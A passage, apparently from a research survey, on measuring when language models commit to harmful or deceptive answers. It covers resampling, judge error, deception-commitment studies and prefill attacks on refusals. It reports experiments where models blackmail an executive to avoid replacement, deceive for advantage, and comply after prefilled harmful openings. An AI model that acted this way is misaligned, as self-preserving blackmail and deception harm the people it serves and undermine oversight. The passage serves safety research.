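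**Sound lower bounds.** The method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also builds a tree, but chooses which branches to extend. It scores each branch by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those produced by harmful answers, then extends the branch with the highest score. When the judge marks a branch harmful, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops extending it. Under the paper's assumption that harm is permanent, this total cannot exceed the true q, because the unexplored branches could only add to it. A poor scoring rule can leave the total further below q, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

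With a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, direct sampling found no harmful answers in any of the four experiments. The tree method usually found some, but its highest lower bound on q was only 0.00000134. For the same prompt and settings, the confidence interval from direct sampling had an upper limit of 0.1, so q could lie anywhere in a range of almost five orders of magnitude. At least three of the experiments judged harm using a list of forbidden words. Under this rule, an answer counts as harmful once the model writes a listed word, whatever follows, but so does a warning that mentions the word.

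In principle, a lower bound on q could prove that a prefix had passed the 1 − ε threshold. For ε = 0.05, a bound of 0.95 would be enough. But the same harmful answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. A partial tree includes only a few of them, so its total probability may stay small even when q is close to 1.

**Importance sampling** draws samples from a model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes the less safe model by adding a vector to the original model's activations. Each sampled answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights over all samples, with safe answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of q.

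The two-branch example shows the arithmetic. The original model opens by complying with probability 0.02. Suppose the altered model does so with probability 0.5 and behaves identically afterwards. Answers with the complying opening get a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and answers that open with a refusal get 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Out of 100 samples, 45 on average are harmful after the complying opening and 0.05 after a refusal. The estimate is therefore

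(45 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 1.96) / 100 ≈ 0.019

which is the true value. Direct sampling would need about eight times as many samples for the same accuracy. Most of the remaining error comes from refusals that turn harmful, because the altered model produces them even less often than the original and each one has a large weight. Importance sampling is least reliable for routes to harm that the altered model neglects.

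The paper reduces this risk by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by using the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. It reports that this gives results close to those of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it estimates probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not test the smallest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 in a trillion.

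The same calculation would work from any prefix, since a prefix is just more context, but the altered model might need new settings. It would help most after a refusal, where q is low. When q is near 1, safe endings are the rare event, so the altered model would have to be safer than the original.

In **transition path sampling**, Dorman and colleagues repeat their cut-and-regrow procedure many times, with an acceptance rule that favours extreme values of some score, such as reading difficulty. This produces a chain of increasingly unusual stories. They run several chains that favour extreme values to different degrees, so that the chains cover different parts of the range. They then use a statistical correction to combine the chains into one estimate of how often the original model produces each score.

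The estimates reached probabilities several orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could reach with a similar number of tokens. They still required on the order of a billion tokens for 100-token stories from a model with only 8 million parameters. The estimates for the rarest stories had not fully settled, but Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to have the right order of magnitude.

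Harm is harder to target than reading difficulty, which varies smoothly. If nearly every completion gets a harm score of zero, the acceptance rule has almost no score differences to act on. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest. A reward model could supply one. Weighted ensemble sampling, another method from physics, also needs a measure of progress, because it copies promising prefixes and drops others.

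Transition path sampling produces some information about individual prefixes as a by-product. Before the acceptance rule applies, each new ending is an ordinary continuation of the prefix at the cut, so recording whether it was harmful would add one sample to the estimate of q at that prefix. But a single chain rarely cuts at the same prefix many times, so these records would need to be combined across similar prefixes or supplemented by resampling.

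### Errors of the judge

Since q depends on the judge, an automated judge's verdicts can be wrong only when they stand in for another standard, usually the verdict of careful human readers. Harmful answers rarely allow the mechanical check that Merrill and Srivastava use for deception.

Two rates describe the error: s, the share of truly harmful completions that the judge marks harmful, and f, the share of safe ones that it marks harmful by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the true and measured rates, which for q is

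measured q = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Published comparisons with human labels show how large the effect can be. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in audio-language models, compared a judge with human readers on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 completions with human labels. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of harmful completions, and its other scores imply a false alarm rate of about 16%. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B caught only 17.4%, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. If these rates held for every completion, the three judges would return the following values:

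| True q | SARSteer judge | Trained classifier | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

False alarms distort q most when it is low. The SARSteer judge would make a prompt with q = 0.019 look eight times as risky as it is, but would hardly change a value of 0.95. Missed harm lowers the whole profile. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the measured q could never cross 1/2, and no jump could reach the 0.3 cutoff. Kapoor and colleagues use this model to judge their branches, but their instructions to it differ from Gao's, and Gao did not tune the wording, so the 17.4% may not apply to their results.

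If s and f are known, the relation can be reversed:

q = (measured q − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from human-labelled completions. The correction works poorly for a weak judge because it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. For Qwen2.5-7B the denominator is about 0.165, so at a true q of 1/2 and N = 50 the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for a perfect judge.

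The correction also assumes the error rates are the same at every prefix, which is doubtful. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were responses that began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous. Such continuations are common after a refusing opening and rare after a complying one. A single value of f, estimated from a mixture of responses, would therefore correct too little at some prefixes and too much at others. A more careful study would have people label continuations from several parts of the profile.

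Error rates also depend on the subject and origin of the text. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance on answers to adversarial prompts.

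### Unfinished text and length limits

Resampling gives the judge finished completions, whereas tree methods and safety filters often have to judge text that breaks off in the middle. Such a fragment may not show how the completion will end. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies the missing future tokens as a basic weakness of filters that read an answer while the model is writing it. *SentGuard* (2026) judges only at the ends of sentences, which gives the filter more complete text and requires fewer calls than judging every token.

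*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) makes judgements of fragments more consistent by marking an onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes an answer unsafe. Every prefix that ends before the onset counts as safe, and every later one counts as unsafe. If an answer opens with a refusal but then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. This turns one label for the whole answer into a label for every prefix, with little extra work. But these labels record whether harm is already present, so they cannot replace q.

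Even resampling produces fragments if a length limit cuts continuations short. The limit should apply to the whole completion, including the prefix, so that a harmful ending is defined the same way for every prefix. Suppose every possible answer to a prompt turns harmful at token 300, so that q = 1 from the start. If each continuation can add only 100 tokens, the measured q will be 0 for prefixes shorter than 200 tokens and 1 for longer ones. The profile will show a jump at token 200, even though the true q is 1 throughout.

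The martingale property provides a check for such mistakes. The measured q should stay constant across positions when averaged over ordinary completions that weren't selected for being harmful. A steady drift suggests that the length limit, the sampling settings or the judge's treatment of fragments changed between positions.

Some continuations will still be unfinished at any practical limit, and counting them all as safe hides the uncertainty. If 30 of 50 continuations end harmfully, 15 end safely and 5 reach the limit without a clear verdict, the harmful share is between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on how those five would have ended. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

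## What has resampling shown about when models commit?

Resampling experiments have found that some answers depend on a single token or sentence, while many others become settled gradually. Most of these experiments involve mathematics, factual questions or deception. Few involve harmful requests, so the results may not fully apply to them.

### Single tokens that change an answer

In an early study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tracked how the likely final answer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 changed from token to token. They started from one answer the model had written. At each position, they took up to ten tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next and sampled 30 continuations after each. A second language model extracted the final answers. They weighted these by the probabilities of the alternative tokens to get a distribution over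 final answers at every position, the equivalent of q for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Each answer took about a million tokens to analyse, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

They then tested each profile for change points, positions where the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly. They also computed a survival rate, the chance that ordinary sampling completes the answer without picking a token that substantially changes this distribution.

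| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (simple yes-or-no puzzles) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (open-ended maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
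| StoryCloze (stories with two permitted endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA answer, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer for the first 33 tokens. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. Some influential tokens looked trivial. In a maths answer, the most likely result was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

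CoinFlip has no change points, yet its survival rate is only 0.20. This can happen because a change point must appear on the path the model took, whereas the survival rate reflects the chances of leaving that path. Many small chances can add up without an abrupt shift at any one position.

The exact values are uncertain because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in a sample. This counts likely wordings twice, so the result can differ from the unweighted share of endings that defines q. The weighting may also add noise, because long texts differ so much in probability that a few of the 30 continuations can dominate the result.

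### Sentences that matter and sentences that come back

Later experiments mostly used reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed traces sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors*, since a trace can run to thousands of tokens. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. At every sentence they sampled 100 continuations and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed.

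A resampled sentence often means the same as the original, and comparing the two then shows little about the original's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared continuations that kept the sentence with continuations where the model wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and revisited earlier steps, changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

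They also tried a method that needs less compute, which interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. With this method, calculations mattered most. The results differ because the forced answer changes when a calculation appears, even if the earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain. Forced answers therefore tend to place commitment too late, and they don't estimate q, which depends on how the model would continue if it weren't interrupted.

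A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured this as what they call resilience, the number of times they had to resample before a sentence's content stopped reappearing. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

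Sentences about the model's own survival were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing for good after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects, but this difference appeared only when Macar and colleagues limited the comparison to continuations in which the plan never reappeared. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

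A sentence that keeps coming back causes little or no jump in q, because most continuations would have included its content anyway. Any commitment happened earlier. Part of the larger effect measured for plans may come from how continuations were selected. A continuation can hardly end in blackmail without planning it at some point, so discarding every continuation that contains a plan also discards most that end in blackmail.

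Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other traces, had effects close to zero on average. On-policy sentences, which had similar meanings but were generated by the model itself at that point, had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. Inserting an off-policy sentence can therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of a similar on-policy one.

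Another of their experiments shows a model committing to an answer without a decisive sentence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and let the model continue from longer and longer parts of each trace. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually. Some rise was inevitable because every chosen trace ended in that answer, but it could have been a single jump, so the gradual shape is a real finding about how the hint worked.

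### When deceptive answers become committed

Merrill and Srivastava's deception study is by far the largest of these experiments. They built five settings in which deceiving someone is advantageous, without telling the model to deceive.

| Setting | The model's role | Deceptive action |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Card player | Announcing a rank that does not match the cards |
| Maze Guide | Guide who earns money for each instruction | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
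| Investment Advisor | Adviser who earns commission | Recommending the worst product, which pays the highest commission |
| Car Sales | Seller who knows the car's defects | Concealing the defect the buyer asks about |
| Offer Negotiation | Job candidate | Claiming a better offer that does not exist |

The four models were GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava collected 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive traces for each model and setting. They drew 50 continuations from each tested prefix and looked for jumps of more than 0.3 in either direction.

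| Model | Deceptive traces with an upward jump | Average position | Honest traces with a downward jump | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The positions show where the first jump occurs, as a percentage of the trace's length, and exclude traces without a jump. Qwen-7B's traces average 43 sentences, and in a trace of that length, 66.5% falls around sentence 29. Positions also vary between settings. GPT-OSS-20B's upward jumps came on average 47.5% of the way through the trace in Car Sales and 71.6% in Offer Negotiation.

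#### Traces without a jump

Averaged over the four models, about 65% of the deceptive traces have no upward jump. One likely reason is that deception was already probable before the model wrote anything, since all five settings reward it. Once q exceeds 0.7, it cannot rise by more than 0.3.

The honest traces support this explanation. If q starts high, deceptive traces have little room to rise and honest traces have more room to fall. GPT-OSS-20B fits this pattern, with upward jumps in only 16.0% of its deceptive traces but downward jumps in 71.0% of its honest ones. Qwen-7B shows the reverse, most clearly in Maze Guide, where 81.8% of deceptive traces have an upward jump and 1.6% of honest traces have a downward one. Across all 20 combinations of model and setting, the two percentages correlate at about −0.74. Checking the values of q before the first sentence would test this explanation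 directly.

Other traces probably commit gradually. About two thirds of the changes larger than 0.1 are between 0.1 and 0.2. Three rises of 0.15 take q from 0.30 to 0.75 without reaching the cutoff for a jump. The search may also have missed some jumps, because it tested only 14 or 15 prefixes in traces that averaged 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model.

The late average positions therefore apply to only about a third of the deceptive traces, so they do not show that deceptive traces usually stay uncommitted until past the halfway point.

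#### What people see at a jump

Merrill and Srivastava asked paid raters to predict the model's action from a passage of its reasoning that ended either just before the jump or one sentence later. Five raters judged each of 100 examples, all of which ended in deception. Before the jump, the majority verdict was "deceptive" in 26.1% of cases and "unclear" in the rest. With the extra sentence, "deceptive" verdicts rose to 78.7%.

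Other raters read the full reasoning and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. In 34.2% of responses, they found no such sentence. When a majority agreed on a sentence, it matched the jump in 96.8% of cases. Individual raters' choices matched the jump less often, from 63% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B to 88% for Llama-8B.

Many jumps happen at sentences that explicitly state what the model will do, which is useful to a person reading the reasoning. But the raters saw only traces with a detected jump, so their verdicts don't measure whether people could recognise gradual commitment.

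#### Signals that transfer between settings

The words in a sentence were a poor guide to whether a jump was happening. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings, tested them on the fifth, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen jump above a randomly chosen other sentence. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best word-based classifier scored 0.544 for upward jumps. The vocabulary differs too much between settings, with "commission" common in the investment setting and "conceal" in car sales.

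Classifiers did better when they used attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The most useful features measured how strongly the model drew on its current sentence compared with earlier text, and how this changed between sentences. Attention features scored between 0.641 and 0.729, depending on the model, and adding the model's internal activations raised the best score to 0.755. That is well above guessing, but a classifier with that score would still often rank an ordinary sentence above a real jump.

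#### Changing the attention heads

To test whether particular heads help to cause a jump, Merrill and Srivastava used a method called patching:

1. They took the deceptive sentence at a jump and an honest continuation of the same prefix.
2. They ran the model on both and recorded the output of each attention head.
3. They ran it again on the deceptive sentence, replacing the output of selected heads with the values from the honest continuation.
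4. They measured how far this reduced the average probability of the sentence's tokens.

They used only the card game to select the heads, which made up 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. Patching these heads reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% on new examples from the game and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other settings. Patching the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect.

A stricter comparison replaced the outputs of the selected heads with values from unrelated deceptive sentences. For GPT-OSS-20B, this reduced the probability by 67.1% in the card game, compared with 75.4% for honest values. The gap was wider for Qwen-7B, at 32.5% and 57.6%. Since values from deceptive sentences also lowered the probability, much of the effect comes from disturbing these heads at all, and the honest content accounts for the rest.

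Patching also measures the probability of one particular sentence, whereas q covers every way the model could go on to deceive. If that sentence becomes less likely, the model might write a different deceptive one instead. Merrill and Srivastava therefore ran a small test that measured the deception rate directly. In Qwen-7B, they shifted the selected heads towards their average honest values for the first 50 tokens after high-risk prefixes, and the rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

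In Maze Guide, any move off the shortest path is labeled deceptive, even if the model made an honest mistake. Some of the commitment measured there may therefore be to a wrong move rather than to misleading anyone.

### A choice made in one token

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests a case in which the model must state its choice in a single token. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was given 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harmful actions. The model could protect the goal only by taking the harmful action. It first picked one of two labelled options, then had to act using one of two tools.

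The experimenters also inserted each possible choice into the text and sampled what followed. The probability of harm after a token is the same whether the token is inserted or sampled, and inserting it shows what follows even when the model would almost never make that choice.

The harmful action followed about 98.1% of the time after the harmful choice, and 3.4% of the time after the refusing one. If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful option, then before the choice

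q ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × w

At w = 0.5, q is about 0.51 before the choice, and one token then moves it to 0.98 or 0.03. The same two rates worked almost equally well for all 252 conflicts, so nearly all the variation between conflicts came from w.

The design makes such a large jump more likely, because the action stage gives the model little more than a chance to repeat its choice and no long stretch of text in which to change it. Jaipersaud and Creager limit their claim to this format.

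They also ran 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts with tools. The model took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but in 84% it neither took the action nor refused it. Since q counts both refusals and these runs as safe, a low q can mean either that the model refuses or that it never reaches a decision. When the prompt stated the facts and explained that only the harmful action would protect the goal, the rate of harmful action was 45.3%.

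### Committed and persistent reasoning failures

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for signs of commitment in a single trace. They used the model's uncertainty about each next token to predict whether its final answer would be wrong. For each of 23 combinations of model and test set (or part of one), they compared predictions from the first 128 to 2,048 tokens with predictions from the full trace.

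In 14 combinations, an early part of the trace predicted failure best. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures, and they call the length of that early part the commitment point. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, the full trace generally predicted failure at least as well as an early part did.

The evidence for two separate kinds of failure is fairly weak. The average advantage of the early part in the committed group was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 14 combinations in this group show an advantage, but this follows from how the group was defined, so it isn't independent support. Picking the best of several lengths also tends to exaggerate the advantage.

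The commitment point in Thoria and colleagues' work marks how much text gives the best prediction of failure across many questions, while q describes the possible endings of one particular prefix, so the point need not match any feature of q. To explain committed failure, they use the example of a model that gives the same wrong answer on nearly every fresh attempt. For such a question, the probability of failure is close to 1 before the first token, so the model was committed from the prompt onwards, even if its uncertainty remained informative for several hundred tokens.

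### From deception to harmful requests

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the closest match for harmful requests, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) collected 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline prompts and tested four reasoning models. They sampled five reasoning traces for each prompt and five final answers after each trace. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance.

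Fixing the trace removed much of the variation between answers. With GPT-OSS-20B, scores after a fixed trace had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. This model had almost always committed to refusing or complying by the time it began its visible answer.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then generated ten continuations from each prefix, moving through the traces sentence by sentence. They reported results for two models, with 32 prompts each. In R1-Distill Llama-8B, the variation often collapsed after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually through the trace.

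Merrill and Srivastava also studied both of these models. When Llama-8B's deceptive traces contained a jump, the first one came on average 58% of the way through. The same model can evidently commit at very different points in different tasks, so the average position of a deceptive jump is not a good estimate of where it commits to a harmful answer. The comparison is inexact, however, because one measure locates the first large jump in a single trace and the other averages the remaining uncertainty over many traces.

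Both studies also chose situations in which the outcome was uncertain. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If every score were 0 or 1, q would start between about 0.24 and 0.76. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations that had produced both honest and deceptive traces. A safety-trained model's q for a clearly harmful request usually starts far lower, so its completions can contain far fewer large jumps on average. In the completions that do turn out harmful, q must rise from that lower starting point.

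A reply can also open with a refusal and still turn harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined 110 harmful requests after further training on harmful material had weakened a model's safeguards. For 32 of these requests, the model had at least a 90% probability of starting with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases the reply began by refusing and later turned harmful. The rate might be much lower in a model with intact safeguards, but the result shows that a refusing opening and a safe completion need separate measurements.

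Two of these findings depend least on the task, so they are the most likely to carry over to harmful requests. A model can commit in one token or gradually over many sentences, and the text around a jump may look unremarkable. Researchers still need to measure where and how often jumps occur on harmful requests.

A study that matched the deception work would need to sample ordinary replies to a broad set of harmful requests, including ones the model nearly always refuses. It would have to report q before the first token, so that readers could tell whether the model committed early in the reply or was already committed by the end of the prompt. It should test every token in the opening of the reply and could test sentence by sentence after that. For reasoning models, it should profile the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. It should also profile safe replies, weighted by how often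 they occur, and put replies that neither comply nor refuse in a separate category.

For short replies without reasoning, the computation would be manageable. Suppose q averages 0.001 before the first token. Finding 1,000 harmful replies would take about a million samples, or 500 million tokens at 500 tokens each. Testing 15 prefixes in each harmful reply and in 1,000 safe ones, with 50 continuations per prefix, would add 1.5 million continuations, or 375 million tokens at 250 tokens each. The total is about 1% of what Merrill and Srivastava generated.

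Judging the replies would be harder. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 10,000 safe replies in the first million samples, ten times the number of harmful ones. People would have to check the flagged replies before the profiling could begin.

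## How much harmful text must be in place before a model stops refusing?

Often no harmful text is needed. In many models, a few tokens that agree to a harmful request make a refusal much less likely, even if they contain no harmful detail. Researchers found this by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and having the model continue from it. Resampling gives the same information more slowly for a safety-trained model, because such a model rarely starts to comply by itself.

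### Refusing openings in base models

The idea of shallow alignment comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues released in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. They argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its reply. Refusals do tend to begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a safety-trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

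Qi and colleagues tested how much such openings matter by inserting them into the replies of base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training.

| Inserted opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
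| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A two-word refusing opening lowered the average q of the Llama base model from 0.69 to 0.16, although nobody had trained it to refuse. In ordinary language, a text that starts by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, which explains the drop. With the longest opening, the base models did about as well as their safety-trained versions did without any inserted text (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). Safety training could therefore achieve most of its measured effect by making refusing openings more likely, without changing how the model continues after them.

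Qi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the safety-trained and base models token by token. They took a harmful answer to each request from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its usual safeguards. At each position, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, then measured how much their next-token probabilities differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

D = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln(P_aligned(v) / P_base(v))

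The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and D is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. Suppose the only options are to refuse or comply. If the aligned model refuses with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.30, D is about 1.09. If both refuse with probability 0.02, D is 0.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the start of a harmful answer is in place, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model does. But the divergence measures only how much the predictions differ, so finding out whether the difference makes an answer safer requires measuring harm directly.

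### Harm against prefilled length

For this measurement, Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first 5 to 40 tokens of the same GPT-3.5 answers and let the model continue. They also tested a version of the model they had trained to recover from such openings.

| Tokens inserted | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
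| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The original model's rate was close to zero without inserted text, so the first five tokens account for about three quarters of the total rise. The next 35 tokens add only 15 percentage points.

These percentages are averages over many requests, so they do not give q for any single prefix. An average of 51.5% could mean that q is near 1/2 for every request, in which case ten tokens leave most answers undecided. It could also mean that q is near 1 for half of the requests and near 0 for the rest, in which case ten tokens determine nearly all the answers. Sampling many continuations from each prefix would show which is true.

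The averages do, however, limit how many prefixes can be past the point of no return. If the average q after 40 tokens is 0.57, at most 60% of the prefixes can have a q of 0.95 or more, because 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. So for at least two fifths of the requests, 40 tokens of a harmful answer did not take this model past the point of no return at ε = 0.05.

### Training a model to turn back

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The model learns to give the refusal a high probability despite the text before it. Such reversals are rare in ordinary training data because people hardly ever write them.

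Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, each with an answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases k was zero, so the refusal came at the start. In the other half, k was a random number from 1 to 100. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the original model's own answers, to preserve the trained model's other abilities.

After this training, the harmful share stayed below 5% at all four tested lengths. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed by less than half a point. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, consistent with the training affecting more than the opening.

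All four tested prefix lengths fall within the 1 to 100 token range used in training. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse after harmful prefixes of these lengths, but longer prefixes need a separate test.

### Longer prefixes and other models

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer prefixes, up to 2,500 tokens. They generated long harmful answers with a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned, inserted the beginnings of these answers into other models' replies, and searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 25 inserted tokens cut the refusal rate of many models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and between 0% and 15% with longer prefixes.

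Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received recovery training. After 500 inserted tokens, it still refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the original Gemma refused in at most 1.3%. They conclude that recovery training only moves the failure deeper into the answer. The figures support a somewhat more favourable reading. This training places refusals only within the first hundred tokens, so a model that refuses about half the time at 500 tokens has partly generalised beyond the depth it was trained on.

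But 50 further training steps on harmless instructions cut the model's refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Even where models almost never refused, a probe could still detect harm in their internal activations, and reinserting the marker that opens the model's turn often made them refuse again.

Training on examples without inserted text can also help. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly located a direction in a model's activations that produced refusals, blocked it, and trained the model to refuse without it, so that the model would have several independent ways of refusing. They tested five models trained this way on 200 harmful requests with 5 to 25 inserted tokens, and a trained classifier judged the answers. Averaged over models and insertion lengths, the share of answers judged harmful fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

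This average combines very different results. Three of the trained models gave harmful answers in at most 5.5% of cases at every length, while Llama3-8B did so in 83.5% to 87.5%. Llama3-8B contributes about 17 of the 21.7 points, and the other four models average about 6%. Yet the trained Llama3-8B gave no harmful answers to the 200 requests when Coalson and Hong inserted nothing, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed how it behaves after a complying opening.

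Larger surveys confirm that prefilled text can overcome refusals and that models differ in how well they resist it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models from six providers and obtained harmful answers from all of them, although one reasoning model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, was clearly more resistant than the other large models. Under a single test condition, *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) recorded harmful answers in 1% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 56% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

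There is therefore no single number of tokens at which models stop refusing. Token counts are also a crude measure of harm, because five tokens may contain only an agreement to help, whereas 500 tokens of a harmful answer usually contain the harmful content itself.

### A missing refusal is not the final outcome

Zhang and colleagues count refusals, while Qi and colleagues count harmful answers, so their percentages do not add up to 100. A model that uses no refusal phrase within 50 tokens may still refuse later or ramble without saying anything useful, and one that does may go on to comply, as the weakened model in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* often did.

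If a share s of continuations contains a refusal phrase, then

q = s × (harmful share with the phrase) + (1 − s) × (harmful share without it)

Suppose 8% of continuations contain a refusal phrase, and 10% of these end harmfully, compared with 60% of the rest. Then q is 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.60, or 0.56. An 8% refusal rate is therefore compatible with a q close to the one Qi and colleagues measured after 20 tokens, but also with a q of 0.9 if nearly all continuations without a refusal phrase end harmfully. Coalson and Hong chose their trained classifier over keyword matching partly because it agrees well with human readers.

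After a long prefix, such as 500 tokens of a detailed harmful answer, q may be close to 1 even if the model refuses at once, because the harm is already written. The refusal still prevents more harmful text, but the experiment no longer measures whether the completion can end safely. Judging only the new text avoids attributing the prefix to the model, but it measures something other than q, which is defined for the whole completion.

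### How often the model would write such a prefix

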